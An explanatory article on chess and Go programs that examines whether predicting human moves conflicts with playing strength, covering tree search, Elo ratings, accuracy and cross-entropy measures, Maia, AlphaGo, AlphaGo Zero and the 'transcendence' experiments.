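# Predicting human moves and playing well: how far the two goals conflict in game AI

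## How are human-move prediction and playing strength measured?

Chess and Go are two-player board games in which both sides see the whole board and chance plays no part. Chess players move pieces over 64 squares and try to trap the opposing king, while Go players place stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines and try to surround more territory than the opponent. Programs had overtaken the best humans at chess by about 2005, and in 2016 a program beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international Go titles. Nearly all the work on such programs aimed to find the move most likely to win.

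A smaller line of work aims to predict the move a person will make, mistakes included. Such programs serve as realistic practice opponents and are also used in coaching tools and cheat detection, as Dziwniel and Lu point out in *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (2026). In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) distinguish between asking which move a player should make and asking which move a human will make. People try to win too, so the answers are often the same. The evidence is mixed on whether programs get worse at predicting human moves as they get better at playing. Programs that learn from human games predict people better than far stronger self-taught programs do, but among self-taught programs, the stronger versions have often predicted people better than the weaker ones.

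### How a program chooses a move

A modern chess program feeds a position into a neural network, a very large formula whose settings come from training. A policy network gives each legal move a probability. If three moves, A, B and C, are worth considering, it might give them 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A value network estimates who will win, here on a scale from −1 (a certain loss) to +1 (a certain win). In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues merged the two into a single network with two outputs, and many later programs use the same design.

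The program could stop there and play A. A policy network that picks its move in this way, without looking ahead, is a raw network. Stronger play needs look-ahead, and the usual method is Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which explores promising continuations and averages their estimated results. It works in many short passes. Each pass starts from the current position and at every step follows the move with the highest score:

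Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √(Σ_b N(s,b)) / (1 + N(s,a))

Here s is the position and a is a move. P is the policy network's probability for the move, N is the number of earlier passes through it, and Q is the average value from those passes (0 before the first). The constant c sets the weight of the second term, which favours moves with a high P that the search has seldom tried. When a pass reaches a new position, the value network evaluates that position, and the program includes the result in the average for every move along the path.

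Suppose that c is 1 and, for simplicity, that every pass through A brings back 0.1 and every pass through B brings back 0.4. All scores start at zero, so let the first pass go to A, the move with the highest probability. The second goes to A as well. Before the third, A scores 0.1 + 0.6 × √2/3 = 0.38 and B scores 0 + 0.3 × √2/1 = 0.42, so the search tries B, gets a better result and keeps returning to it. After ten passes B has six visits, A has four and C has none. The program plays B, the most visited move, where the raw network would have played A. (Silver and colleagues ran 1,600 passes for each move.)

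The probabilities themselves can come from two kinds of training. Imitation learning trains the network to reproduce recorded human moves. Self-play trains it on games against itself, with winning as the goal. Silver and colleagues used essentially one loss function, the quantity that training drives down, for both:

(z − v)² − Σ_a π(a) ln p(a) + a small penalty on large settings

The first term compares the value estimate v with the actual result z. The second compares the policy network's probabilities p with a target π. In self-play, the target is each move's share of the search visits, which in the example is 0.4 for A and 0.6 for B. In imitation learning, the target is 1 for the move the human made and 0 for all others, and the value term was also given much less weight. The same network design can therefore serve either aim, depending mostly on the choice of π.

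### Playing strength

The standard measure of strength is the Elo rating, a number for each player such that the difference between two ratings gives the expected score between them. A win counts 1 and a draw ½. For players with ratings R_A and R_B, the expected score of A is

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A player rated 1700 can expect to score 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.5)) = 0.76 per game against one rated 1500, or 76 points from 100 games. Silver and colleagues equate the same gap with a 75% chance of winning. Their paper prints the formula with e instead of 10, which would give 62%, so they evidently meant 10. On Lichess, the free website that supplies nearly all the chess data in this field, some players are 2,600 points apart, which Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024) count as 13 of these 200-point steps in *Maia-2*.

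Researchers rate a new program by having it play opponents with known ratings and calculating its rating from the results. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, rated their chess program Allie this way. They used the International Chess Federation's table, in which a 75% score corresponds to a performance rating 193 points above the opponents' average rating.

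A rating has meaning only within the pool of players that produced it. Lichess uses Glicko-2, a descendant of Elo, and keeps a separate rating for each speed of play. Tang and colleagues warn that a player rated 1800 in its "rapid" games is clearly weaker than one rated 1800 in its faster "blitz" games. The self-play program Leela Chess Zero has an internal rating scale that is not comparable to Lichess's. Programs that mostly play earlier versions of themselves also tend to get inflated ratings, so Silver and colleagues tied their scale to matches against the human professionals Fan Hui and Lee Sedol.

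### Accuracy and cross-entropy

Researchers usually measure human-move prediction by move-matching accuracy, the share of positions from real games in which a program's first choice is the move the person played. This measure is simple and works for any program that outputs a move, but it reflects only the program's first choice.

Cross-entropy takes in the rest. For each position it looks up the probability p that the model gave to the move the person made, takes −ln p, and averages over all positions. Lower is better. Consider a position that many people have faced, with two models that try to predict them:

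| Move | Share of people who play it | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

Both models rank A first, so both score 50% accuracy. The cross-entropy of Model 1 is −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.94. For Model 2 it is −(0.5 ln 0.9 + 0.4 ln 0.05 + 0.1 ln 0.05) = 1.55. Model 2 scores worse mainly because it gives B a probability of 5% when 40% of people play it. No model can score below 0.94 here, because that much comes from variation in the human moves. Model 2's excess of 0.61 is the KL divergence between the human distribution and the model's, a measure of how far one probability distribution differs from another.

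Some papers report perplexity, which is e raised to the cross-entropy. It is the number of equally likely moves that would give the same uncertainty, about 2.6 for Model 1 and 4.7 for Model 2. Real models have similar perplexities. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained a program called Maia-3 to predict human chess moves. A small version of it has a cross-entropy of 1.387, or a perplexity of about 4, and an accuracy of 55.4%. Tang and colleagues report perplexity because a small gain in accuracy can hide a larger gain in the predicted probabilities.

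A conventional engine that outputs one move and no probabilities in effect gives every other move a probability of zero, so its cross-entropy becomes infinite the first time a person plays a different move. Comparisons between engines and human-trained models therefore mostly use accuracy.

### Why no predictor reaches 100%

People in the same position play different moves, and even one player will not always repeat a choice. Write p(a|s) for the share of people who play move a in position s. A predictor has to name a single move, f(s), and it is right with probability p(f(s)|s). It does best by naming the likeliest human move every time, the one that people of the relevant strength play most often. The best possible accuracy is therefore the average over positions of that move's probability:

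E[max_a p(a|s)]

Four invented positions show how the choice of test positions limits a predictor's accuracy. In the first, a piece has just been captured and 98% of players recapture. In the second, two sound moves split players 55 to 45. The third is quiet, with many reasonable plans, and 30% of players choose the most popular one. In the fourth, 70% of players find a winning combination. A perfect predictor would score (0.98 + 0.55 + 0.30 + 0.70) / 4, or 63%. Adding one more recapture like the first would raise the maximum to 70%, even though the players and the predictor would be the same.

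The same reasoning applies to a program that plays to win. Its f(s) is the best move it can find, so it loses accuracy relative to the ceiling in positions where that is not the most likely human move.

The accuracy ceiling also depends on the predictor's inputs. Suppose that 70% of weak players choose A in some position and 80% of strong players choose B. With equal numbers of each and no way to tell them apart, B is the better guess and is right 55% of the time. A model that also takes the player's rating as an input, which is called skill conditioning, can predict A for weak players and B for strong ones, and is right 75% of the time. Including earlier positions can also improve accuracy. Monroe and colleagues found that adding the seven preceding positions raised the accuracy of their small model from 54.0% to 55.4%, while going back 31 positions gave no further improvement.

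Nobody has directly measured the ceiling on prediction accuracy in chess. Most positions outside the opening occur only once, so researchers can't compare the moves many players chose in the same position. Monroe and colleagues instead infer the ceiling from where accuracy stops improving. Their larger models were considerably better at predicting strong players' moves but only slightly better for weak players, for whom accuracy seems to level off near 50%. They attribute this to weak players' inconsistency, which is plausible, but a plateau can have other causes. Zhang and colleagues found that doubling the size of Allie raised accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points, whereas halving its training data lowered it by a full point, and concluded that the supply of human games was the main limit.

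### Why percentages from different papers do not compare

The mix of positions in a test set can change any model's score, as well as the ceiling. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg set conventions that much of the later chess work follows. They built nine test sets from Lichess games, one for each 100-point rating band from 1100 to 1900, with about 500,000 positions in each. They left out bullet games, in which each player has a minute or less for the whole game. They also dropped the first ten ply of each game (a ply is one move by one player), because people play many openings from memory, and moves made with under 30 seconds left, because those may be random.

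On these sets their Maia models, a family of networks each trained on players in one rating band, reached up to 52.9%. The model trained on 1900-rated players achieved that figure when tested on 1900-rated players; the 1100 model never got above 50.8%. Zhang and colleagues later tested the same family on 884,049 positions from 2022 blitz games by players of all strengths. They used the Maia model closest to the players' rating for each game and got 51.6%. Other papers report further figures for the same models, including *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021).

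| Measured by | Games and players | Maia model | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg | no bullet, rated 1900–1999 | 1900 | 52.9% |
| Jacob and colleagues | separate sample, rated 1900–1999 | 1900 | 53.2% |
| Tang and colleagues | rapid, rated over 2000 | 1900 | 53.2% |
| Tang and colleagues | rapid, rated up to 1600 | 1900 | 48.5% |
| Zhang and colleagues | blitz, all ratings | nearest in rating | 51.6% |

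Chance explains very little of this spread, since the margin of error with 884,049 positions is about 0.1 points. Most of the drop from 52.9% to 51.6% is expected, because the first figure is the best single case and the second is an average that includes players far outside the range Maia learned from. The later test may also have understated Maia by withholding the preceding moves. Zhang and colleagues describe Maia as using only the current board, but the original models also used the previous 12 ply, which McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found added about 3 points.

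Dziwniel and Lu show this more cleanly. They ran one unchanged model, the largest Maia-3, on games from May 2026 under three sets of rules for which moves to count. It predicted 57.46% of moves with Maia-3's own exclusions, 57.04% on blitz games with the openings and time trouble left in, and 55.45% on all games, including bullet. The two-point difference between the highest and lowest scores is larger than the 1.2-point margin by which Maia-3 had set a new record on the Allie test set (57.1% against 55.9%).

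Their results also suggest that moves made in time trouble are partly predictable. They trained a model that takes the clock as an input, and it matched 59% of the moves that players made with less than 5% of their time left, against 55% when more than half remained. The positions differ, so time pressure may not be what makes the moves easier to predict. Average centipawn loss, the distance from an engine's best move in hundredths of a pawn, rose from 60 with ample time to 136 in the worst time trouble. A test that leaves these moves out therefore excludes many of the worst moves people make.

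Player strength matters in a similar way in Go. Silver and colleagues trained a network on amateur games, and it matched 60.4% of moves in other games from the same collection but only 54.3% in games between professionals.

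## How strong does a program become by imitating humans?

Between 2014 and 2016, Go programs that predicted human moves better also played better. Their policy networks learned to predict moves from records of human games, without using the results. This training made the programs strong, but still much weaker than the best human players.

### Better prediction and stronger play in Go

Until late 2014, the strongest Go programs matched 35% to 39% of expert moves. That December, two teams did better with deep neural networks. Clark and Storkey (2014), in *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go*, reached 44.4%. Maddison, Huang and colleagues (2014), in *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, reached 55.2% with a 12-layer network and 27.4 million training positions from KGS, an online Go server. They also trained smaller networks and had each raw network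 play GnuGo, an older program without a neural network.

| Player | Human moves matched | Games won against GnuGo |
|---|---|---|
| 3 layers, narrow | 37.5% | 3.4% |
| 3 layers, wide | 48.0% | 61.8% |
| 6 layers | 51.2% | 84.4% |
| 10 layers | 54.5% | 94.7% |
| 12 layers | 55.2% | 97.2% |
| Clark and Storkey, 8 layers | 44.4% | 86% |
| Human, 6 dan | 52% | 100% |

In the first five rows, wins rise whenever accuracy does. The last two rows, for the human and for Clark and Storkey's network, don't fit this pattern. The human, a co-author ranked 6-dan (amateur dan ranks on KGS run from 1 up to 9), guessed other people's moves about as well as the 6-layer network did but never lost to GnuGo. Clark and Storkey's network won more often than a network with higher accuracy. Clark and Storkey had left out one highly predictive input, the age of each stone on the board, because they believed it would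 hurt the network's play.

Later figures from AlphaGo, the program that went on to beat Lee Sedol, support that belief. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, tried several sets of inputs and had each raw network play against the one AlphaGo used in matches. With little more than the stones as input, a network matched 47.6% of human moves and won 25% of its games. Adding the age of the stones raised accuracy to 54.7% but wins only to 30%. Adding the number of empty points next to each group of stones left accuracy at 54.7% and raised wins to 38%. So an input can help a program predict human moves while doing little for its play, or improve its play while doing little for its predictions.

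With the inputs held fixed, strength rose steeply with accuracy. AlphaGo's best imitation network reached 57.0% accuracy, against 44.4% for the best network from any other group, not counting Maddison's team, which overlapped with AlphaGo's. Silver, Huang and colleagues plotted AlphaGo's win rate against the accuracy of the policy network inside it, for networks that matched roughly 50% to 59% of the moves they had trained on, and concluded that small improvements in accuracy led to large improvements in strength. Raw networks of three sizes, with accuracies of 54.6%, 55.4% and 55.9%, won 36%, 50% and 67% of their games against the match network. By the Elo formula, the difference in win rate across that 1.3-point gain in accuracy corresponds to about 220 rating points.

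An even larger jump in strength came from Darkforest, a program that Tian and Zhu (2015) describe in *Better Computer Go Player with Neural Network and Long-term Prediction*. It predicted 57.1% of moves correctly, only two points more than the network of Maddison and colleagues, yet it won 72.6% of its games against Pachi, a program based on Monte Carlo tree search, compared with 11.0% for theirs. The higher accuracy explains only part of this improvement. The first version, which learned to predict one move ahead from KGS games, won 27.3%. Training on professional games and on the next three moves at once, with a few extra inputs, raised this to 59.0%, and better tuning raised it to 72.6%. Tian and Zhu suspected that accuracy was an imprecise measure because some moves are much more critical than others. A network can predict nearly all the routine moves and still lose by missing one or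 two critical ones.

### AlphaGo's two policies

AlphaGo's designers then refined a copy of their imitation policy by self-play. The copy played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself, and training made its moves more likely after a win and less likely after a loss. After one day and 1.28 million games, it won more than 80% of its games against the original. Without search, it also won 85% of its games against Pachi.

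AlphaGo played better when its search used move probabilities from the imitation policy rather than the self-play policy, even though the self-play policy was stronger without search. Silver, Huang and colleagues give no figure for the difference. They suggest that the imitation policy worked better because people choose a diverse set of promising moves, whereas training to win concentrates on the single best one.

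That could matter because the MCTS formula delays the first visit to a move with a low probability. In the earlier example, the policy gave the better move, B, a probability of 0.3, and the search first tried it on the third pass. If the policy instead gives A 0.98 and B 0.01, the search first tries B on pass 260. A program may run that many passes from the current position, but most positions deeper in the tree get only a few, so the search would never try a move like B there.

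A policy can therefore play well on its own and still guide a search poorly, because the search needs the best move to be among the candidates and can then identify it. Similarly, in the experiment with the inputs, adding the age of the stones barely helped the raw network but raised the win rate from 15% to 34% when both sides used AlphaGo's search. The network's speed also matters in a search. The 57.0% network reached that accuracy by averaging its predictions over the eight rotations and reflections of the board, which took 55 milliseconds per position instead of 7. It won 69% of its games as a raw network but 5% inside the search. The match version used a faster network with an accuracy of 55.4%.

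It is unclear whether the search benefited from human moves as such or only from a wider spread of probabilities. A self-play policy with flattened probabilities might have worked as well, but the AlphaGo paper reports no such test. It also does not report how many human moves the self-play policy matched, so how much predictive accuracy was lost through self-play is unknown. For judging positions, however, a value network based on the self-play policy's games worked better in AlphaGo than one based on the imitation policy's games.

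### How an imitator can outplay its teachers

Suppose 100 chess players of similar strength face the same position. Forty find the best move, and the other sixty make six different mistakes, ten players each. A player picked at random is right 40% of the time. A network that has learned these proportions and always plays the most common human move is right every time, because forty players chose the best move and only ten chose each mistake.

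In another position, 45 players find the best move and the other 55 fall into the same trap. The network always falls into the trap, so it does worse than the average player. Choosing the most likely move removes mistakes that differ from person to person but makes shared mistakes more frequent.

A program can also sample its moves, and a setting called the temperature, τ, controls how strongly it favours the most popular move. The program raises each move's probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. At τ = 1 it plays every move as often as people do, so it is right 40% of the time in the first position. At τ = 0.5 its accuracy there rises to 0.4² / (0.4² + 6 × 0.1²), or 73%, and it approaches 100% as τ approaches 0.

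In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into theorems. A model "transcends" its teachers if its expected reward is higher than the best teacher's. They proved that this cannot happen at τ = 1 when all the teachers contribute equally in every position, because a perfect imitator's reward is then the average of the teachers' rewards, which cannot exceed the best teacher's. At low temperatures, transcendence is possible if always playing the imitator's most likely move would beat the best teacher. They proved that this condition holds for a single teacher who plays perfectly except for occasional random moves, and for several teachers who are each perfect in some positions and random in the rest. In both cases mistakes are spread evenly over all the moves, so neither includes positions where many players make the same mistake.

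### The *Transcendence* experiments

The same team tested the prediction in chess with Lichess games from January to October 2023. They trained three models, each only on games by players rated up to a set limit: 1000, 1300 or 1500. Each model had 50 million parameters and learned to continue the written record of a game one character at a time. The team gave it no board or rules, and it lost if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

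The team rated the models by having them play against three of the weaker levels of Stockfish, a leading chess engine. They first estimated the levels' Lichess ratings at 1552, 1842 and 2142 by having them play Maia bots. Each model then played 100 games against each level, at temperatures from 0.001 to 1.5.

At τ = 0.001, the 1000 and 1300 models both reached a rating of about 1500, roughly 500 and 200 points above the strongest players in their training data. They surpassed those players only at low temperatures, as the theory predicted. Across the 1000 model's moves in 100 games, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the share that matched Stockfish's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%. It raised the estimated chance of winning by only 2.15 percentage points per move on average, but by much more in a few positions, as one would expect if the main benefit is avoiding occasional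 blunders.

The 1500 model did not surpass the players it imitated. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues attribute this to a lack of diversity. Stronger players' moves vary less, which leaves fewer scattered mistakes to remove. They found less variation in the games of the higher-rated groups, but could measure it only in positions that had occurred more than 100 times, mostly in openings and endgames. This excludes most of the middlegame, where most positions are unique and many games are decided. A simpler possible explanation is that roughly 1500 was the limit for a model of this size that isn't given the board position, since the two successful models ended at about the same rating even though the players they imitated were 300 points apart.

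The ratings are somewhat uncertain. *Transcendence* compares models with people through a chain of Maia bots and Stockfish levels. *Mixture of Masters* (2026), which reviews 13 papers on chess language models, warns that ratings estimated in different ways cannot be fairly compared with each other or with Lichess ratings. But an error of 500 points seems unlikely, since the margins of error on the Stockfish ratings were about 45 to 60 points.

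No one seems to have independently replicated the result in chess. The closest follow-up, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), came from a team with several of the same members and used invented facts instead. They simulated 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts and made independent errors about the rest. A language model trained on the experts' statements answered more than 80% of questions correctly when it always gave its most likely answer, but stayed close to the experts' own level at temperature τ = 1. Abreu and colleagues add that real people often share misconceptions, so a majority vote will not always help.

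### Where imitation of people stops

Programs that imitate humans do worse relative to the players they imitate as those players get stronger. Jacob and colleagues cite the public Lichess ratings of the Maia chess bots as evidence. At low temperatures, the weakest Maia appears to outplay the 1100-rated players it imitates. From each model to the next, the bot's rating rises much less than the players' rating, and the model trained on players rated 1900 to 1999 falls hundreds of points short of them. The exception is bullet chess, where people have almost no time to calculate.

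Go networks show the same compression. Maddison and colleagues gave their network the player's rank as an input, so they could set it to play like a 1-dan or a 9-dan player. Against a fixed opponent, it won 49.2% of games when set to 1 dan and 67.9% when set to 9 dan, a difference of about 135 Elo points, give or take 50. One dan rank on KGS is worth roughly 230 points, so human 1-dan and 9-dan players are about 1,840 points apart.

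AlphaGo's raw imitation policy learned from the games of players ranked 6 to 9 dan and was rated 1517 in the team's internal tournament. Pachi, ranked 2 dan on KGS, was rated 1298, and Crazy Stone, ranked 6 dan, was rated 1929, which puts the policy at about 3 or 4 dan. Darkforest's best raw network learned from professional games and settled at 3 dan on KGS. These results agree with Jacob and colleagues' summary that pure imitators in Go have stayed at a middling expert level even when trained on masters' games.

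Predicting a particular strong player more accurately does not necessarily make a program stronger either. *CHSM8* (2026) describes a chess imitation model trained further on the games of 14 individual players, including the grandmasters Wesley So and Hikaru Nakamura. Accuracy rose for 13 of the 14, by up to 3.2 points, but strength stayed within 40 Elo points of the original model's 1890. The Nakamura version moved furthest towards its player's choices and also lost the most strength.

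An imitator stops outplaying the players it learned from when they make few scattered mistakes, but this doesn't explain why one would play worse than they do. A network that had learned its players' move probabilities exactly would play about as well as their average even at τ = 1. Maia 1900 must therefore be missing good moves that its players find in positions that matter. The most likely reason is that strong players look ahead and a network without search does not, which would also explain the bullet exception. Darkforest's mistakes fit this explanation. Tian and Zhu found that it understood the whole board very well but sometimes lost local fights that needed exact calculation. Adding search raised it from 3 dan to 5 dan.

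### Imitating an engine instead

Raw networks can play far better than this when they imitate an engine. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) also began with human games, 10 million from Lichess, but kept only the positions. Stockfish took 50 milliseconds per legal move in every position to estimate the chance of winning after that move. This produced 15.3 billion estimates, about 29 per position. A network with 270 million parameters learned to predict these estimates, and it plays the move with the highest predicted chance of winning.

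Without looking ahead, this network earned a blitz rating of 2895 against people on Lichess but only 2299 against other bots. Ruoss and colleagues offer three possible reasons: people resign lost positions that a bot would play on, ratings in the two pools may not match, and bots may punish tactical mistakes more severely. They describe the network's play as grandmaster level, grandmaster being the highest title in chess. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) avoid that label because online ratings run well above those from face-to-face play and nobody has tested these networks in long games.

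The fair way to compare the student with its teacher is by their ratings against bots. Stockfish, at the same 50 milliseconds per move, was rated 2713, which is 414 points above the student. With that gap, the student would score about 8% against Stockfish on average. There was little reason to expect it to outplay its teacher, since a single strong engine makes few of the scattered mistakes that a student can average away.

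Even so, the student is far stronger than any Maia model, so the lack of search can't fully explain why human imitators are weak. Size may explain some of the difference, and the training data probably explains more. A human game records one move per position, which may be a mistake, while Stockfish graded every possible move. In a smaller test, Ruoss and colleagues trained one network only on Stockfish's best move and another on all the grades. The first solved 65.7% of chess puzzles and the second 83.3%. Further tests suggested that most of this gap came from the second network's larger number of training examples.

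The strongest raw networks since then still learn by imitating a search. The best one, from the Leela Chess Zero project, learned to predict the share of visits MCTS gave each move in self-play games. Miłosz and colleagues trained it further by self-play without search, so that it would learn to win on its own, but this added at most about 17 Elo points (±8). A version they trained only on puzzles solved 96.8% of them, up from 93.9%, but lost 258 Elo points in full games.

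Repeating the imitation has brought much larger gains. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026) describes QUEEN, a language model that went through seven rounds of training to reproduce the results of a search. Its rating rose from 1782 to 2697. The rating fell in one round, from 2539 to 2434, but this may be chance, since each model played only 32 games.

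## What did AlphaGo Zero show about predicting professional moves?

The version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol learned from human games before it began self-play. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind presented in October 2017, started with only the rules and learned entirely by self-play. It became the strongest Go program of its time. Without search, its network still chose the same move as professionals in about half of positions, slightly less often than a network trained to imitate people.

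### One network, trained two ways

Silver and colleagues trained the same network of 20 blocks (small groups of layers) in two ways. They trained one copy for three days to predict the moves of amateurs on the KGS server. They started the other from random settings and trained it for three days through self-play, which produced 4.9 million games.

In each round of self-play, the best network so far played 25,000 games against itself, using search to choose every move, and training continued on the most recent games. After every 1,000 training steps, the new version played 400 games against the best one and replaced it if it won more than 55% of them. The team later repeated the process with a 40-block network, which trained for 40 days on 29 million games.

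They then tested all three networks on professional games from the GoKifu collection. The last column below gives the error in predicting the winner, where lower is better.

| Network | Training | Professional moves matched | Error on winners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 blocks | imitation, 3 days | 54.3% | 0.207 |
| 20 blocks | self-play, 3 days | 49.0% | 0.177 |
| 40 blocks | self-play, 40 days | 51.3% | 0.180 |

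A typical Go position has more than a hundred legal moves, so a network choosing at random would match fewer than 1% of the professionals' moves. Learning to win therefore took the 20-block network most of the way from that level to the imitator's accuracy. Engineers have also used agreement with professionals to decide when a self-taught program has trained enough. *MLPerf Training Benchmark* (Mattson, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) describes a speed test for machine-learning systems in which one task was to train a self-play program on a small 9 by 9 board until it matched 40% of professional moves.

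However, when both 20-block networks played with search, the self-play program became stronger than the human-trained one within 24 hours of training. After 72 hours, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. Because AlphaGo Zero predicted professional moves less accurately but played better, Silver and colleagues thought it might be learning a strategy "qualitatively different to human play".

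### What a gap of five points can show

The accuracies alone give little support to that reading. Even the imitator missed 45.7% of the professionals' moves, and the self-play network of the same size missed 51.0%. The accuracies also don't show whether the two networks chose similar moves. Both could have been right in as many as 49.0% of positions or as few as 3.3% (54.3 + 49.0 − 100). Settling this would require a position-by-position comparison, which the paper does not include.

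A small gap in accuracy can still reflect a real difference in strategy if the unusual moves cluster in one part of the game. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2020) found that games between Korean professionals lasted 216 moves on average. If a program made ten unusual moves per game and otherwise matched people as well as the imitator does, its accuracy would be at most 4.6 percentage points lower than the imitator's, which is close to the gap that Silver and colleagues measured.

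The 40-block network trained for longer than the smaller network and matched 2.3 percentage points more of the professional moves. This is evidence against a simple trade-off in which programs match fewer human moves as they get stronger. The 40-block network was also twice as deep, so the experiment doesn't show whether size or training made the difference.

In the later *ELF OpenGo* project, Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019) rebuilt the method at Facebook with a 20-block network and tracked how well it predicted moves in 1,000 professional games from 2011 to 2015. Its accuracy levelled off at about 46% after 125,000 of the 1.5 million training steps, but it kept getting stronger. It took about a million steps to match the team's earlier prototype, which had won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals, and by the end it was beating that prototype 60% of the time.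 The early plateau in accuracy suggests that AlphaGo Zero's extra 2.3 points came mainly from its larger network, although the two projects differ in too many details to be sure.

Training the imitator on amateur games may have made the gap look smaller than it is. A network trained on professional games might have matched more of the professionals' moves.

The accuracies are also for raw networks, while the program that won 100–0 used search. In the team's internal tournament, the 40-block network had a rating of 3,055 on its own and 5,185 with search. By the Elo formula, the raw network would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program. Search must therefore change many important moves, but Silver and colleagues do not report how often the full program agreed with professionals.

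The nearest figure comes from KataGo, a later program built on the same method. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) ran KataGo with search on 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021, and the players had chosen its preferred move about 40% of the time. That is well below 49%, but search may not be the reason, because the study covered only the first 60 moves of each game, when players usually have more reasonable options.

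The paper does not report how accurately AlphaGo Master predicted professional moves. Master used the same network design and self-play method as AlphaGo Zero but started from human games, so its accuracy would have shown how much of its human training remained after self-play. Master had beaten top professionals 60–0 online, and AlphaGo Zero's 40-block version won 89 of 100 games against it.

### New corner sequences

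AlphaGo Zero's openings are better evidence of a change in strategy. Go players learn joseki, standard sequences of moves in a corner that give both sides an acceptable result. Silver and colleagues tracked how often joseki appeared during the three days of self-play. AlphaGo Zero found five that are common in professional games, including the small avalanche.

The corner sequences that AlphaGo Zero played most often also changed as it trained. After 10 hours, the most frequent one included a weak move. After 47 hours, it was the 3-3 invasion, in which a player places a stone three lines in from both edges of a corner that the opponent has begun to claim. Professionals often play this too. AlphaGo Zero later found a variation that professionals had not known, and began to play it more often. In corner play, the program first moved towards human practice and then away from it, and it grew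 stronger throughout.

A joseki, a standard sequence of corner moves, takes up only a small part of a game, so a new one barely affects accuracy over all moves. This may explain why AlphaGo Zero's network matched professionals' moves almost as often as a network trained to imitate them, even though AlphaGo Zero played openings that no professional had seen.

*Very simple statistical evidence that AlphaGo has exceeded human limits* (2020) reports a difference that extends beyond the corners. It compares the distances between successive stones in samples of 55 games. AlphaGo's pattern was extremely unlikely to arise by chance from professional games, and the professionals' pattern was similarly unlikely to arise from ordinary players' games. This shows that the styles differed, but it doesn't show how many individual moves differed.

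Some of the differences were weaknesses in the programs. In a ladder, one player chases a group of stones diagonally across the board, and nearly every move is forced. Human beginners learn early to check whether the chase will succeed, but AlphaGo Zero learned ladders only late in its training, and ELF OpenGo never fully mastered them. When Tian and colleagues tested ELF OpenGo on 100 ladder positions, it still made mistakes late in training, even with the search raised from 1,600 to 6,400 passes per move.

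Professionals' play has also changed since then. *PGD* (Gao, 2022) used KataGo to analyse 98,043 professional games from 1950 to 2021. The share of moves that matched KataGo's preferences rose sharply after 2016, mainly in the first 50 moves, as players began to copy the programs. The same self-play network would therefore probably predict moves in recent games more accurately than in older ones. AlphaGo Zero's accuracy of about 50% was measured on games by professionals who had not yet had a chance to learn from it.

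### Predicting winners and predicting moves

Self-play did better than imitation at another kind of prediction about human games, namely who would win. The error in the table is the average squared difference between the value estimate and the result, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A network that rated every position as even would score 0.25. The imitator reduced that error by 17%, to 0.207, and the 20-block self-play network reduced it by 29%, to 0.177. (One sentence in the authors' manuscript states the opposite, that the imitator predicted outcomes better. It contradicts their own table, and since the next sentence is about predicting moves, they probably meant moves there too.)

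The comparison was unequal. To stop the imitator from memorising results, Silver and colleagues gave the value term in its training only a hundredth of the usual weight. The imitator probably also had far fewer results to learn from, since the KGS collection that Maddison and colleagues used contained 160,000 games, against 4.9 million from self-play. Still, the self-play network predicted the results of professional games better without having seen any human game, so training to win improved at least one kind of prediction about people.

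To separate the effects of network design from those of the training data, Silver and colleagues also trained four networks on the same 2 million self-play games and gave each of them AlphaGo Zero's search. Replacing the older type of network from the Lee Sedol match with the newer type improved predictions of professional moves and added more than 600 Elo points. Merging the separate policy and value networks into one slightly lowered prediction accuracy but added about another 600 points.

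Merging the networks could lower accuracy and still increase strength because accuracy depends only on the policy, while strength also depends on how well and how quickly the program evaluates positions. A single network needs less computation than two, and the merged one also made smaller errors in predicting winners. None of the four networks was trained on human games, so the lack of human examples doesn't explain the merged network's small loss of accuracy.

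### Does disagreement reveal human error?

A few months after the paper came out, Gavin Leech used its accuracy figures in a blog post to argue that human experts are often wrong. He reasoned that even the best players make suboptimal moves at least half the time, because AlphaGo Zero plays far better than any person and would choose a different move from a top professional about half the time. Go's few rules and quick, objective feedback also make it excellent for learning, so people should have mastered it more fully than most fields. He concluded that experts in more complex fields probably also make suboptimal decisions at least half the time. Facebook AI (2019) drew a similar but narrower conclusion from ELF OpenGo, that many moves by even the best professionals are suboptimal.

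Leech's argument combines facts about two different programs. AlphaGo Zero with search plays far better than people, but the 50% figure is for the raw network alone. That network's rating of 3,055 was slightly lower than that of the early AlphaGo that beat the European champion Fan Hui, and much lower than that of the version that beat Lee Sedol (3,739). When the raw network disagreed with a top professional, the professional may often have been right.

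A player who disagrees with a stronger one has not necessarily made a mistake, since a position can have several equally good moves. People also disagree with each other about as often. Maddison and colleagues tested a 6-dan amateur who failed to guess 48% of other players' moves, but this alone does not show that all of those moves were mistakes.

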